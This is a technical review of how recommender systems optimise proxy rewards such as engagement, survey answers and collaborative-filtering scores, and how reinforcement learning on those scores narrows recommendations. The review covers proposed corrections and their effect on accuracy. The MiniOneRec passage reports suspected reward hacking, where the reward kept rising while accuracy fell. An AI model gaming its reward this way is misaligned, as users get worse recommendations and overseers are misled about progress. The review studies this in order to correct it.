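A platform that sees sessions lengthen from five items to six can't tell whether the benefit to the user has grown by a fifth or halved. If it keeps increasing moreishness (how strongly each item makes the user want another), sessions lengthen until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove that when only moreishness changes, the longest sessions occur exactly where the user's benefit reaches zero. This holds even though the platform in their model aims only to make its users happy.

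Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since it may also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.8 times p in the same example, the net benefit climbs from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.84, by which time sessions have doubled to more than ten items. Higher engagement therefore means greater benefit only until p reaches 0.5, and you can't tell from session length alone where that turning point is.

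The model assumes that users correctly judge what a visit will be worth to them. Without that assumption, people could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off. The model also leaves out addiction, in which past use changes how much someone gains from later use.

Impulsive choices can affect fairness too. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between films that strangers had recommended. They randomly varied whether a stranger's name suggested the participant's own group or another. Participants favoured their own group, especially when rushed. A recommender trained on the rushed choices was more biased against the other group than one trained on unrushed choices.

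Agan and colleagues then examined two Facebook algorithms in the United States. News Feed learns from quick reactions to posts, while People You May Know learns from slower decisions about whom to befriend. News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than users' stated interest in them would justify. Posts by same-race friends in the bottom quarter of a user's preferences ranked, on average, nearly as high as posts by friends of another race in the second quarter. The researchers found no detectable bias in People You May Know. They saw the same pattern across the two algorithms between Hindus and Muslims in India. Because the algorithms differ in many other ways, the laboratory experiment is better evidence that haste causes the bias.

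A trained model can also spread such a bias. It predicts clicks from the average for similar posts, so if some users avoid posts by one group, its predictions can fall for all of that group's posts, even for users who don't share the bias.

### The audit of Twitter's ranking

How far a real feed departs from what its readers want is an empirical question. Besides the ratings described earlier, the survey of 806 Twitter users by Milli and colleagues covered the emotions and politics of the tweets and how they made readers feel. A browser extension collected the engagement-ranked tweets while hiding them from view. Comparing them with the latest tweets from followed accounts separates the effect of the ranking from people's own choices about whom to follow. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. Relative to the latest tweets, the engagement-ranked ones differed as follows,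 in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |

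Milli and colleagues expected engagement ranking to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms want people to come back. Instead, all four emotions increased. The ranking seems to select tweets that provoke emotion in general. Readers mind this mainly when the subject is politics, where they rated the ranking's choices lower.

Re-ranking the tweets by stated preference cut partisanship, mainly by removing tweets from the other political side. It also made the feed happier, less sad and less anxious. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers' views of the two sides showed no statistically significant improvement over engagement ranking. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side didn't increase.

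By contrast, Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference on Facebook reduced favouritism based on race and religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may prefer their own political side deliberately, not just on impulse. If so, asking people to reflect will make a feed fairer to some groups but not to others.

The audit covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than the Twitter users in a national survey. The algorithm also influenced the comparison feed, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them.

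### What happens to qualities the reward leaves out

Neither clicks nor watch time directly measure how varied a feed is or who gets the attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out what happens to such omitted qualities when a system keeps optimising. In their model a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the reward covers only some of them. They assume that:

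- more of any attribute is better for the person, other things being equal
- the attributes compete for limited resources, so that lowering any one of them makes room for more of another
- each attribute has a minimum
- the reward always rises with the attributes it covers, and the system pushes it as high as it will go.

The paper's first theorem is that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and earn a higher reward, so it would not have finished optimising.

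The gains might outweigh the losses. The second theorem gives the conditions under which they don't, and the person eventually ends up worse off than any given level. First, an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Second, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns to each attribute, with some technical conditions, satisfy the second requirement.

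Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a recommender as their example, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement quality. If these two start at 1 each and the others at 7 each, the total is 16. As the system shifts resources towards the rewarded pair, the total first rises to 20, with all four at 5, so the designers would see a real improvement early on. The total then falls to 14.1, with the rewarded attributes at about 7.1 and diversity and well-being at 0.

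Exposure fits the assumption about limited resources well because a shop's page has a fixed number of places, and a place that goes to the oil can't go to the shampoo. In the earlier example of 1,000 shoppers, aiming only for accuracy left the oil with no places.

Diversity fits the theorem less well, because accuracy and variety can rise together as a recommender learns more about individual users. The rule-based reward described earlier did not include diversity, yet the number of different items ranked first on the Beauty data rose. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the end point of optimisation. A real recommender usually starts well short of the best achievable trade-off, and training stops long before the reward reaches its maximum.

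Fairness fits the theorem worst because more exposure isn't always better, since giving one seller more than it is due is unfair to another. One could define the attribute as closeness to the fair share, but then the theorem applies only if every loss of fairness makes room for more reward. This condition fails whenever the fair arrangement also gets the most clicks. For example, if three shoppers want the shampoo and one wants the oil, showing each shopper what she wants is both fair to the sellers and best for clicks.

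The prediction of unlimited harm doesn't apply to click-trained recommenders either, because diversity can't fall below one item shown to everybody, which is a bad outcome but a limited loss. The theorems explain why qualities the reward omits come under pressure once they compete with it, but researchers have to measure how much those qualities decline.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two precautions help. One is to keep the system from changing any attributes the reward omits, which is hard without a complete list of them. The other is to revise the reward as conditions change, so that it always covers whatever currently matters most. This guarantees an improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes conditions slowly compared with the pace of the revisions. YouTube made this kind of revision when it added watch time.

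### Adding what users say

Ranking without engagement also has drawbacks. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, their time on the platforms fell over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, possibly because the normal rankings included quality measures as well as engagement. Platforms therefore tend to add other signals to engagement instead of replacing it.

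One option is to use negative feedback. Few people use the buttons for it, but Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook included a predicted chance of dislike in its ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Another option is to favour posts that appeal to a politically mixed audience. In an internal Facebook study of comments, this kind of appeal was associated with higher quality. Favouring such posts makes the audience for each post more diverse, but it doesn't necessarily show people a greater variety of posts.

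The most direct option is to ask people about individual items. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this, but in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that asking improved retention. Field experiments have since provided some evidence that it does.

In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), Kuaishou's researchers asked viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" A small separate part of the ranking model learns from the answers, because the far more numerous watch records would otherwise outweigh them. A version of DPO then shifts the main ranking towards videos that viewers called satisfying. In seven-day tests on two of the platform's feeds, "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, watch time rose by about 0.5%, and a seven-day retention measure rose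 by 0.04%.

Meta tested its interest survey on more than 10 million users of Facebook Reels. High ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also says that the new ranking delivered more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones, but gives no figures for this change. If Meta is right, the old ranking favored popular videos partly because it had poor information about people's interests, and better information reduced that bias without any explicit reward for variety. Meta still lists more diverse recommendations among its future work.

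Both experiments trained the ranking on a survey and used the same survey as a measure of its success. Once a platform optimises for survey answers, they become a proxy reward like any other, so better answers are weaker evidence of improvement than they would be in an independent survey. Engagement also rose, but this doesn't show that the ranking improved, because engagement may itself be a misleading signal.

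Attempts to correct satisfaction data can also rely on engagement metrics to measure success. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) treats satisfaction labels themselves as biased and describes a correction that raised every metric in a seven-day test on a short-video platform. The paper presents this result as better alignment with true satisfaction, but the metrics were retention, viewing time and the number of views, likes, follows, forwards and comments.

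### Return visits as a stand-in for satisfaction

A platform could reward long-term retention, but it would have to wait months for each result. It could instead use a surrogate, a measure available now that predicts the later outcome. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, asked users of a large video feed how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Adding these answers to a model that already used engagement data raised its accuracy at predicting next-day return from 78% to 83%. Asking whether the video matched the user's interests, or was worth their time, did not significantly improve the predictions.

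The team then trained a model to predict the answers. They boosted videos with a predicted chance of a positive answer above 0.76 and demoted those below 0.38. Over 14 days, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 percentage points and reports of content by 1.4. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03, with a margin of error of 0.026.

Meta's interest survey used the same question that failed to predict next-day returns here, yet ranking by it improved retention in Meta's test. These findings are compatible because one person's opinion of one video may reveal little about whether they come back tomorrow, while a ranking that chooses better videos for them hundreds of times could bring them back more often.

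Retention is arguably closer to what users value than session length. In the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, the user's reflective side decides whether to visit, so a returning user expects at least some benefit. But the user with a net benefit of 2 and the user with a benefit of zero both return, and habit could bring back someone who gains nothing. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a two-week test don't establish long-term value to users.

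Measuring that value directly is difficult. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after changing its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interaction, and found no difference in well-being between people with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, too little for most experiments to detect. Effects this small on individuals could still matter across a population, and these experiments also miss changes in what people choose to post.

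### Sparse and imperfect answers

Surveys have gaps too. People respond differently depending on the wording, for example "Do you like this post?" or "Is this post good for the world?" Their answers also cluster at the top of five-point scales, which is why YouTube once offered four favourable options and only one unfavourable one. Kuaishou's question appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so the answers exclude people who skipped it immediately. Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this by also asking about skipped videos. But no survey of this kind covers videos that the platform never displayed, so exposure bias remains.

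The larger problem is how few answers there are. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of views, and viewers answer fewer than 2% of those questions, so it gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, a video with five million views might collect a few hundred answers, while one with 500 views has less than a 5% chance of getting any.

Platforms such as Meta therefore use a model to predict the missing survey answers. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with real answers, so they accounted for roughly 4% of the variation. For a niche video, the model has to base its prediction almost entirely on other videos and on the same clicks and watch time that the survey was supposed to correct.

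## Why learned reward scores favour popular items

A learned reward can be a model that predicts survey answers, but researchers who train LLM recommenders on public data rarely have surveys. Some of them instead use collaborative filtering (CF) scores from an older recommendation model, usually SASRec. SASRec takes a shopper's most recent items and gives every item in the catalogue a raw score called a logit. If one item's logit is higher than another's by d, SASRec predicts that the shopper is e^d times as likely to choose it next. During reward training, the reward for each item the LLM recommender proposes is that item's logit.

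### How popularity gets into the scores

A high score for a popular item is often correct. Suppose shoppers buy the best-selling shampoo 100 times as often as a rosemary oil. If a shopper's history gives no clue to her taste, the shampoo's logit should be about 4.6 higher than the oil's, because e^4.6 is about 100. A history that suggests she likes oils can close this gap, but the gap is large. In the SASRec model that Li and colleagues trained on Amazon's Beauty category, the median item's score had a standard deviation of only about 2.1 across shoppers, less than half the gap.

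CF models also exaggerate popularity. In *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained three of these models on three datasets and examined the tables of predicted scores, with a row for each user and a column for each item. Singular value decomposition breaks such a table into a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying one number for every user by one number for every item. In the strongest pattern, the items' numbers were almost exactly proportional to how often people had interacted with each item. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for perfect proportionality, was always above 0.98.

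The strongest pattern in the data captures popularity, so differences in personal taste have to come from weaker patterns, which collaborative filtering (CF) models tend to lose. Engineers describe each user and item with a short list of numbers to save memory and limit overfitting, and a shorter list can hold fewer patterns. The model also learns the strongest pattern first, and training usually ends before the others reach full strength. In the Douban dataset, the most popular 20% of items accounted for 86.3% of interactions, but a basic CF model gave them more than 99.7% of its recommendations.

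Li and colleagues studied SASRec, which was not one of the three models. They averaged its scores for each item over many shoppers and compared the averages with the logarithm of the item's interaction count. Popularity explained 38% of the variation in average scores for Beauty and 67% for Amazon's Sports and Outdoors category. So an item's average score is related to its popularity, but other factors also affect it.

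### Early signs of trouble

Tan and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the CF reward rose on a second dataset, Amazon's Toys and Games category. NDCG@10 there was 0.0197 with the CF reward and 0.0733 with the exact-match reward, compared with 0.0414 and 0.1220 on the industrial data. A reward based on text similarity between the proposed and purchased items failed in much the same way, with an NDCG@10 of 0.0394 on the industrial data, so the problem isn't limited to CF scores.

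This comparison may make CF scores look worse than they are. Its best model has the same accuracy as one that Tan and colleagues trained straight from a general-purpose language model, without supervised fine-tuning. If the other models in the comparison were also trained without it, the one trained on CF scores learned about real purchases only through SASRec's estimates of them.

In *MiniOneRec*, Kong, Sheng and colleagues (2025) started from a fine-tuned model instead. Their usual reward combines the exact-match rule with a ranking term that penalises a wrong item more heavily if the model gave it a high probability. When they replaced the ranking term with SASRec's logits, accuracy fell substantially while the reward again kept rising. They suspected reward hacking but didn't investigate which part of the scores caused it. Differences in scale may have contributed. The exact-match rule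 is worth one point, while logits can differ between items by several points, so the rule may have had little influence on the total.

CF scores may still be useful as one reward among several. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Reasoning for LLM-based Recommendation*, rescaled SASRec's scores, limited them to between −3 and 3, and added them to rewards for matching the purchased item's title and making it more probable. Removing the CF term generally lowered accuracy on the two datasets they checked. *FlexRec* (2026) tested simpler CF methods, which fill in missing feedback from similar users or items, and found that they worked much less well than a model trained to predict the reward. These CF methods were not designed to supply training rewards and do not estimate their uncertainty. Giving less weight to the trained model's uncertain predictions improved the rankings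 further.

These studies mainly measured accuracy. Tan et al. and Kong et al. did track diversity during training, but only among the candidates generated for a single user. *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses popularity bias after supervised fine-tuning but leaves reinforcement learning to future research.

### Splitting the score into two parts

In November 2026, Li and colleagues published experiments on how CF rewards affect variety across users. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, on the Beauty data described earlier and on Sports and Outdoors, which has 19,679 test users and 10,052 items. They used semantic and atomic IDs with each dataset, giving four settings. In each setting, they fine-tuned the model on purchase histories and then ran 400 steps of GRPO with SASRec's logit as the reward. They repeated the reward training with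 three random seeds and reported the averages.

They split the reward for user u and item i into two parts:

r(u, i) = m(i) + e(u, i).

Here m(i) is the item's average score over many shoppers' histories, and e(u, i) is shopper u's score for the item minus that average. To estimate m(i), the researchers used SASRec to score the whole catalogue for 4,000 histories from the training data. On the Beauty dataset with semantic IDs, using 500 histories gave almost the same final result. They then trained one policy on m(i) alone and another on e(u, i) alone.

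Two further rewards served as controls. One was a random number, which tests whether the training procedure narrows recommendations even when the reward carries no information. The other was Kong and colleagues' combination of exact match and ranking. The table gives the number of different items in first place across all test users:

| Reward | Beauty, semantic IDs | Sports, semantic IDs | Beauty, atomic IDs | Sports, atomic IDs |
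| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (after fine-tuning) | 1,317 | 840 | 857 | 463 |
| Random number | 1,313 | 840 | 878 | 459 |
| Exact match and ranking | 1,659 | 788 | 953 | 406 |
| CF score | 837 | 169 | 544 | 168 |
| Item averages only | 32 | 15 | 346 | 130 |
| User-specific remainders only | 1,830 | 699 | 829 | 266 |

Training on the CF score cut the number of different first-place items by 36% to 80%, while training on the random reward barely changed it. Training on the averages alone narrowed recommendations even more. On Beauty with semantic IDs, that model ranked just 32 different items first across 15,750 users, and HR@10 fell from 0.0851 to 0.0318. Training on the remainders alone gave more variety than training on the full CF score in every setting.

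Li and colleagues also varied the weight given to the average. On Beauty with semantic IDs, 358 different items ranked first when the weight was doubled, 837 with the ordinary score, 1,349 when the weight was halved, and 1,830 when the average was removed. The number rose with each reduction in weight they tested in all four settings, which is good evidence that the averages contribute to the collapse. The experiments don't measure how much of the collapse the averages cause. On Sports, the averages can't be the only cause, because using the remainders alone still left fewer different items in first place than before reward training.

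The collapse occurred even though SASRec's own recommendations were varied. When SASRec ranked the catalogues directly, 3,407 different items came first on Beauty and 1,356 on Sports. These rankings used the same scores, including the averages. They were also clearly personal. HR@10 on Beauty was 0.0695, compared with 0.0130 when everyone received the same list ordered by average score.

### How an average can outweigh personal taste

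A small invented example can illustrate how a scorer with varied favourites might train a policy to show everyone the same thing. It isn't a proof, and it doesn't come from Li and colleagues. Two users and three items have these CF scores:

| | Item P | Item A | Item B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User 1 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| User 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Ranking directly by score puts A first for user 1 and B first for user 2. But a policy that can't distinguish the two users earns 5 on average by recommending P and only 4 by recommending A or B, so training pushes it to show P to both. Subtracting each item's average score changes the scores for P, A and B to 0, +2 and −2 for user 1 and to 0, −2 and +2 for user 2. All three items then earn 0 on average, so the policy no longer gains by choosing P.

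A real policy reads each user's history, so it can tell users apart to some extent. Suppose it identifies the user correctly with probability q and recommends the item that this user would like best. With the original scores, it earns

6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q,

which beats the 5 points from P only if q is above 0.75. With the averages removed, it earns 4q − 2, which beats 0 as soon as q is above 0.5. The averages therefore make personal recommendations pay only when the policy is quite sure about the user.

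P is the best choice for a policy that knows so little about its users, just as showing everyone the shampoo gets the shop the most hits. The policy therefore isn't exploiting an error in the scores here.

This explanation remains a hypothesis because Li and colleagues didn't measure how well their policies could tell users apart, but one of their results fits it. They trained policies with atomic IDs on Beauty at three learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the model. The number of different items ranked first fell from 776 at the lowest rate to 544 at the middle rate and 482 at the highest. If the policy had been learning SASRec's personal rankings, a higher learning rate should have moved it closer to the variety in those rankings.

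The items that lost all their first places tended to be fairly popular. In one run on Beauty with semantic IDs, the median item that lost them all was more popular than 81% of the catalogue, compared with 90% for the median item that kept some. The fine-tuned model had probably rarely ranked obscure items first, so they had few first places to lose.

### Centring and standardising the scores

Li and colleagues propose two corrections, which change only the reward and leave SASRec and the training algorithm as they are. Per-item centring subtracts the item's estimated average from its score, which is the same as training on the remainders alone:

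centred reward = r(u, i) − m(i).

Per-item standardisation also divides by s(i), the standard deviation of the item's score across shoppers:

standardised reward = (r(u, i) − m(i)) ÷ s(i).

Dividing by s(i) matters because some items' scores vary much more than others'. Suppose that after centring, the oil's scores are +4 for people who like it and −4 for everyone else, while the soap's are +1 and −1. If a shopper likes both, recommending the oil would earn the policy four times as much reward as recommending the soap, though nothing suggests that she likes the oil more than its other fans do, or more than the soap's fans like the soap. After standardisation, both items earn 1. Li and colleagues set a minimum for the divisor to keep a very small s(i) from turning noise into a large reward, but the results were similar without it.

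Standardisation helped most on Sports with semantic IDs, where it raised the number of different items ranked first from 699 with centring to 1,652. In that setting, training on the CF score had favoured items whose scores varied widely. The average first-place item was at the 75th percentile for score variability before reward training and at the 91st after it. Centring lowered this only to the 86th percentile, while standardisation lowered it to the 71st. On Beauty, the variability of first-place items had risen less, and standardisation raised the number of different items ranked first only slightly, from 1,830 with centring to 1,915.

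A few items account for much of the problem. On Beauty with semantic IDs, Li and colleagues corrected only the 79 items with the highest averages, lowering each to the cut-off, and recovered about 30% of the improvement from centring every item. Timing also matters. Introducing the correction gradually over the 400 steps left 1,223 first-place items, while applying it at half strength throughout left 1,349, although the average strength was about the same. This is probably because a later correction doesn't fully undo the narrowing from early in training.

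### Why other fixes did less

Li and colleagues compared the corrections with four existing methods, again by the number of different items in first place:

| Method | Beauty, semantic IDs | Sports, semantic IDs | Beauty, atomic IDs | Sports, atomic IDs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected CF score | 837 | 169 | 544 | 168 |
| Ten times the KL penalty | 847 | 192 | 543 | 169 |
| Dr. GRPO | 956 | 155 | 547 | 167 |
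| Per-user standardisation | 699 | 205 | 524 | 172 |
| Popularity penalty | 1,377 | 349 | 729 | 214 |
| Per-item centring | 1,830 | 699 | 829 | 266 |
| Per-item standardisation | 1,915 | 1,652 | 874 | 366 |

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the fine-tuned model, so a stronger penalty should in principle preserve more of that model's variety. But raising its coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 changed almost nothing. Both values are small, so a much larger one might still preserve variety, though it would also limit what the policy could learn from the reward.

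*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, to stop language models from writing longer and longer answers to maths problems. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide by the group's standard deviation or by the length of the output. This changes the size of the updates, but training still reinforces the item with the highest CF score in a group most strongly, so it still favours items with high averages.

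Hu and colleagues apply per-user standardisation to CF scores, subtracting the user's average score over the whole catalogue and dividing by the standard deviation of that user's scores. In the example with items P, A and B, this would subtract the same number from all three of user 1's scores, so P would still score higher than B. When the CF score is the only reward, GRPO's normalisation of each group's rewards cancels this rescaling almost completely. The remaining effect comes from limiting scores to between −3 and 3, which can give several of the best candidates the same score. Hu and colleagues add other rewards to the CF score, so in their system the rescaling does affect the balance between them.

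The popularity penalty subtracts up to three points from an item's score, depending on its rank in the catalogue by number of interactions. It was the most effective of the four existing methods, but it corrects for interaction counts, which explain only part of the differences between items' averages. Someone also has to choose its strength. A maximum of three points worked better than one in every setting, but Li and colleagues tried no higher value, so a stronger penalty might work better.

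Even the best correction didn't always restore the original variety. On Sports with atomic IDs, the fine-tuned model ranked 463 different items first. With centring, that number fell to 266, a 43% drop that still counts as exposure collapse under Li and colleagues' 30% threshold. With standardisation, it fell to 366.

### What happens to accuracy

An item's average score helps predict what people will buy, so subtracting it can make recommendations worse. Suppose SASRec gives a shopper a logit of 7 for the shampoo, which averages 6, and a logit of 3 for a wooden comb, which averages 1. The centred rewards are 1 for the shampoo and 2 for the comb, so training favours the comb. But according to SASRec's original logits, she is about 55 times as likely to buy the shampoo next as the comb. Centred rewards favour items that appeal to this shopper more than to other people, which is a different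 goal from predicting her next purchase.

The accuracy results with semantic IDs show where this cost falls. "Mid-popularity" refers to users whose hidden item was outside both the least popular fifth and the most popular fifth of the catalogue. All figures are HR@10:

| Training | Beauty, all users | Beauty, mid-popularity | Sports, all users | Sports, mid-popularity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
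| Fine-tuning only | 0.0851 | 0.0346 | 0.0473 | 0.0123 |
| Uncorrected CF score | 0.0843 | 0.0315 | 0.0418 | 0.0054 |
| Popularity penalty | 0.0852 | 0.0364 | 0.0447 | 0.0100 |
| Per-item centring | 0.0813 | 0.0392 | 0.0433 | 0.0114 |
| Per-item standardisation | 0.0818 | 0.0401 | 0.0464 | 0.0149 |

On Beauty, centring reduced overall accuracy by about 3.6% compared with the uncorrected score, a statistically significant loss. The loss was among users who wanted popular items, whose HR@10 fell from 0.1556 with the uncorrected score to 0.1416 with standardisation. In the other three settings, both corrections raised overall accuracy. On Sports with semantic IDs, standardisation recovered most of the accuracy that training on the uncorrected score had lost.

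For users who wanted mid-popularity items, the loss from training on the uncorrected CF score was proportionally largest on Sports with semantic IDs. Of the 7,563 such users, the fine-tuned model found the hidden item for about 93, the model trained on the uncorrected score for about 41, and the model trained on the standardised score for about 113. With atomic IDs, the corrections also helped these users but still left them worse off than before reward training.

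Average accuracy can stay almost the same despite a shift of this kind. On Beauty with atomic IDs, training on the CF score lowered overall HR@10 only from 0.0899 to 0.0888. Those figures imply that the policy found the hidden item for about 74 fewer users who wanted mid-popularity items, but for more than 50 more users who wanted other items.

An engineer can remove only part of the average. On Beauty with semantic IDs, removing three quarters of it left 1,624 different items in first place and an HR@10 of 0.0841, almost matching the accuracy of the uncorrected score. This looks like a better compromise than full centring on that dataset.

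These systems may also not need the CF score at all. Kong and colleagues' exact-match and ranking reward was more accurate on Beauty than any of the CF-based rewards, with an HR@10 of 0.0876 for semantic IDs and 0.0925 for atomic IDs. The semantic-ID comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Li and colleagues used a higher learning rate for the exact-match reward. The atomic-ID comparison used the same rate, and there the exact-match reward also produced more variety than either correction. On Sports with atomic IDs, however, standardised CF scores were slightly more accurate, at 0.0513 against 0.0501, so a corrected CF score can help, but not reliably.

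Uncorrected scores reduced accuracy much less here than in the experiments by Tan and colleagues and Kong and colleagues. Both used a learning rate about 33 times as high as the one Li and colleagues used for CF rewards with semantic IDs. Stronger training on the same kind of score may reduce variety first and accuracy only later, but nobody has yet tracked both over a single long training run.

### Other models and real shops

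Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other CF models in place of SASRec, which made 16 combinations of CF model, dataset and type of ID, including those with SASRec. In all 16, training on the uncorrected score reduced the number of first-place items, and both corrections increased it again. The largest gain was with one CF model on Sports with semantic IDs, where standardisation raised the number of first-place items from 412 to 3,079 but lowered HR@10 from 0.0475 to 0.0392.

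The variety of a CF model's own rankings poorly predicted the variety of recommendations from a policy trained on its scores. When ranking the Beauty catalogue directly, the CF model put 4,728 different items first, compared with 3,407 for SASRec. With semantic IDs, however, the policy trained on the CF model's scores put only 502 different items first, compared with 837 for the policy trained on SASRec's scores. Engineers therefore need to count the different items the trained policy recommends, as well as checking the scorer before training.

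The collapse also occurred, but was weaker, in two somewhat larger language models, with about 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the Beauty dataset with semantic IDs. The number of different items ranked first fell by 41% and 23%, even though HR@10 rose slightly in both models. Both corrections raised the number of first-ranked items above its level before reward training. Nobody has run these tests on much larger models.

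All of the data come from Amazon purchase histories, and no shopper saw the recommendations. If a shopper would have liked an unfamiliar comb but bought shampoo next, recommending the comb counts as a miss, so offline accuracy may understate the benefit of wider exposure. It could also hide a cost, if people find the less popular items irrelevant and stop looking at recommendations. On a working platform, items' averages would also drift as tastes change and new products arrive, but Li and colleagues calculated them once and kept them fixed. They also did not record who sells the items, so the 1,915 products ranked first after standardisation could still come mostly from a few big brands.

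## How reinforcement learning narrows the range of items

The item averages in CF scores explain only part of the narrowing that Li and colleagues found. Reinforcement learning also tends to concentrate a policy on a few high-scoring items, which can happen even when the scores are accurate.

### The best policy for a given reward

Reward training usually balances expected reward against a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the fine-tuned model. For one shopper, let r(i) be the reward for item i, π(i) the probability that the policy recommends it, and π_ref(i) its probability under the reference model. The objective is

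J(π) = Σ π(i) · r(i) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(i) · ln(π(i) ÷ π_ref(i)) measures how far the policy has moved and β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the policy that maximises J, define

π*(i) = π_ref(i) · exp(r(i) ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(i) and substituting the result into the objective gives

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

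Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π* itself.

In an earlier example, a shopper had a 5% chance of buying the shampoo next and a 4% chance of buying the oil. Under the exact-match rule, the expected rewards are therefore 0.05 and 0.04, which are exactly right. If the reference model recommends each product half the time, the best policy depends on β as follows:

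| β | Shampoo | Oil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

At the lowest β, a true difference of one percentage point almost completely removes the oil from the recommendations. Recommending only the shampoo raises the expected reward from 0.045 to 0.05, a gain of 0.005, while the penalty is 0.001 × ln 2, or about 0.0007.

Li et al. and Tan et al. both set the penalty weight β to 0.001. Tan et al. tried four values from 0.1 to 0.0001 and found that smaller ones generally gave better accuracy, up to a point, so choosing β by accuracy favours weak penalties.

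The formula also suggests why Li and colleagues saw almost no change when they raised β to 0.01. If the shampoo and the oil start out equally likely and the shampoo's CF score is 4.6 higher, β would have to be about 2 for the oil to end up a tenth as likely as the shampoo. GRPO rescales the rewards, but the differences between them usually remain far larger than 0.01.

Some systems weaken the penalty further by updating the reference model during training, as Tan and colleagues did. If engineers replaced the reference with the current policy n times and training reached the optimum each time, the result would be the same as dividing β by n.

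The analysis so far concerns one shopper. If a thousand shoppers all have different favourites, concentrating each person's recommendations on her own favourite doesn't narrow the range across shoppers. That range narrows when the policy can't tell shoppers apart, as in the earlier example with items P, A and B. Real training also stops well short of the optimum, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

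### One step of GRPO

In each GRPO step, a frozen copy of the policy generates the group of candidates. Every token in an item's code then receives that item's advantage, so training pushes the probabilities of all those tokens in the same direction. Similar items share parts of their codes, so a reward or penalty for one also affects the others. Clipping limits the change, and at a common setting a rewarded token gets no further push once its probability is 20% above its value in the frozen copy.

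Dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn a tiny difference in reward into a large advantage. Suppose four candidates have rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50. The average is 0.5025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0043, so the second candidate's advantage is 0.0075 ÷ 0.0043, or about 1.73. Rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 0 would give exactly the same advantage. (Some software uses a slightly different standard deviation, which gives 1.5 in both cases.)

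When one candidate in a group of G scores higher than the rest, which are tied, its normalized advantage is √(G − 1), whatever the size of its lead. This is 3.9 for a group of 16 and would be 22.6 for the groups of 512 that Kuaishou's engineers used in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). If a reward model slightly overrates popular items, this normalization can give a negligible error as much influence as a real preference.

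However, the rescaling was probably not the main cause of the collapse in Li and colleagues' experiments, because Dr. GRPO, which omits the rescaling, did little to prevent the collapse.

### Repeated candidates

A recommender has far fewer valid outputs than a chatbot and often concentrates probability on a few of them, so repeated sampling tends to produce the same items. In 16 independent draws, an item with a probability of 20% has a 97% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 15% for an item at 1% and 1.6% for an item at 0.1%. The item at 20% appears about three times on average, and each copy adds to the update. An item that doesn't appear receives no reward, even if the shopper would like it.

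Tan and colleagues measured diversity as the number of different items in a group divided by the group's size. With ordinary sampling, this ratio fell sharply during training. They also tried generating 24 candidates and keeping 16, giving priority to the item the shopper actually chose and then to items not yet in the group. Diversity still fell considerably.

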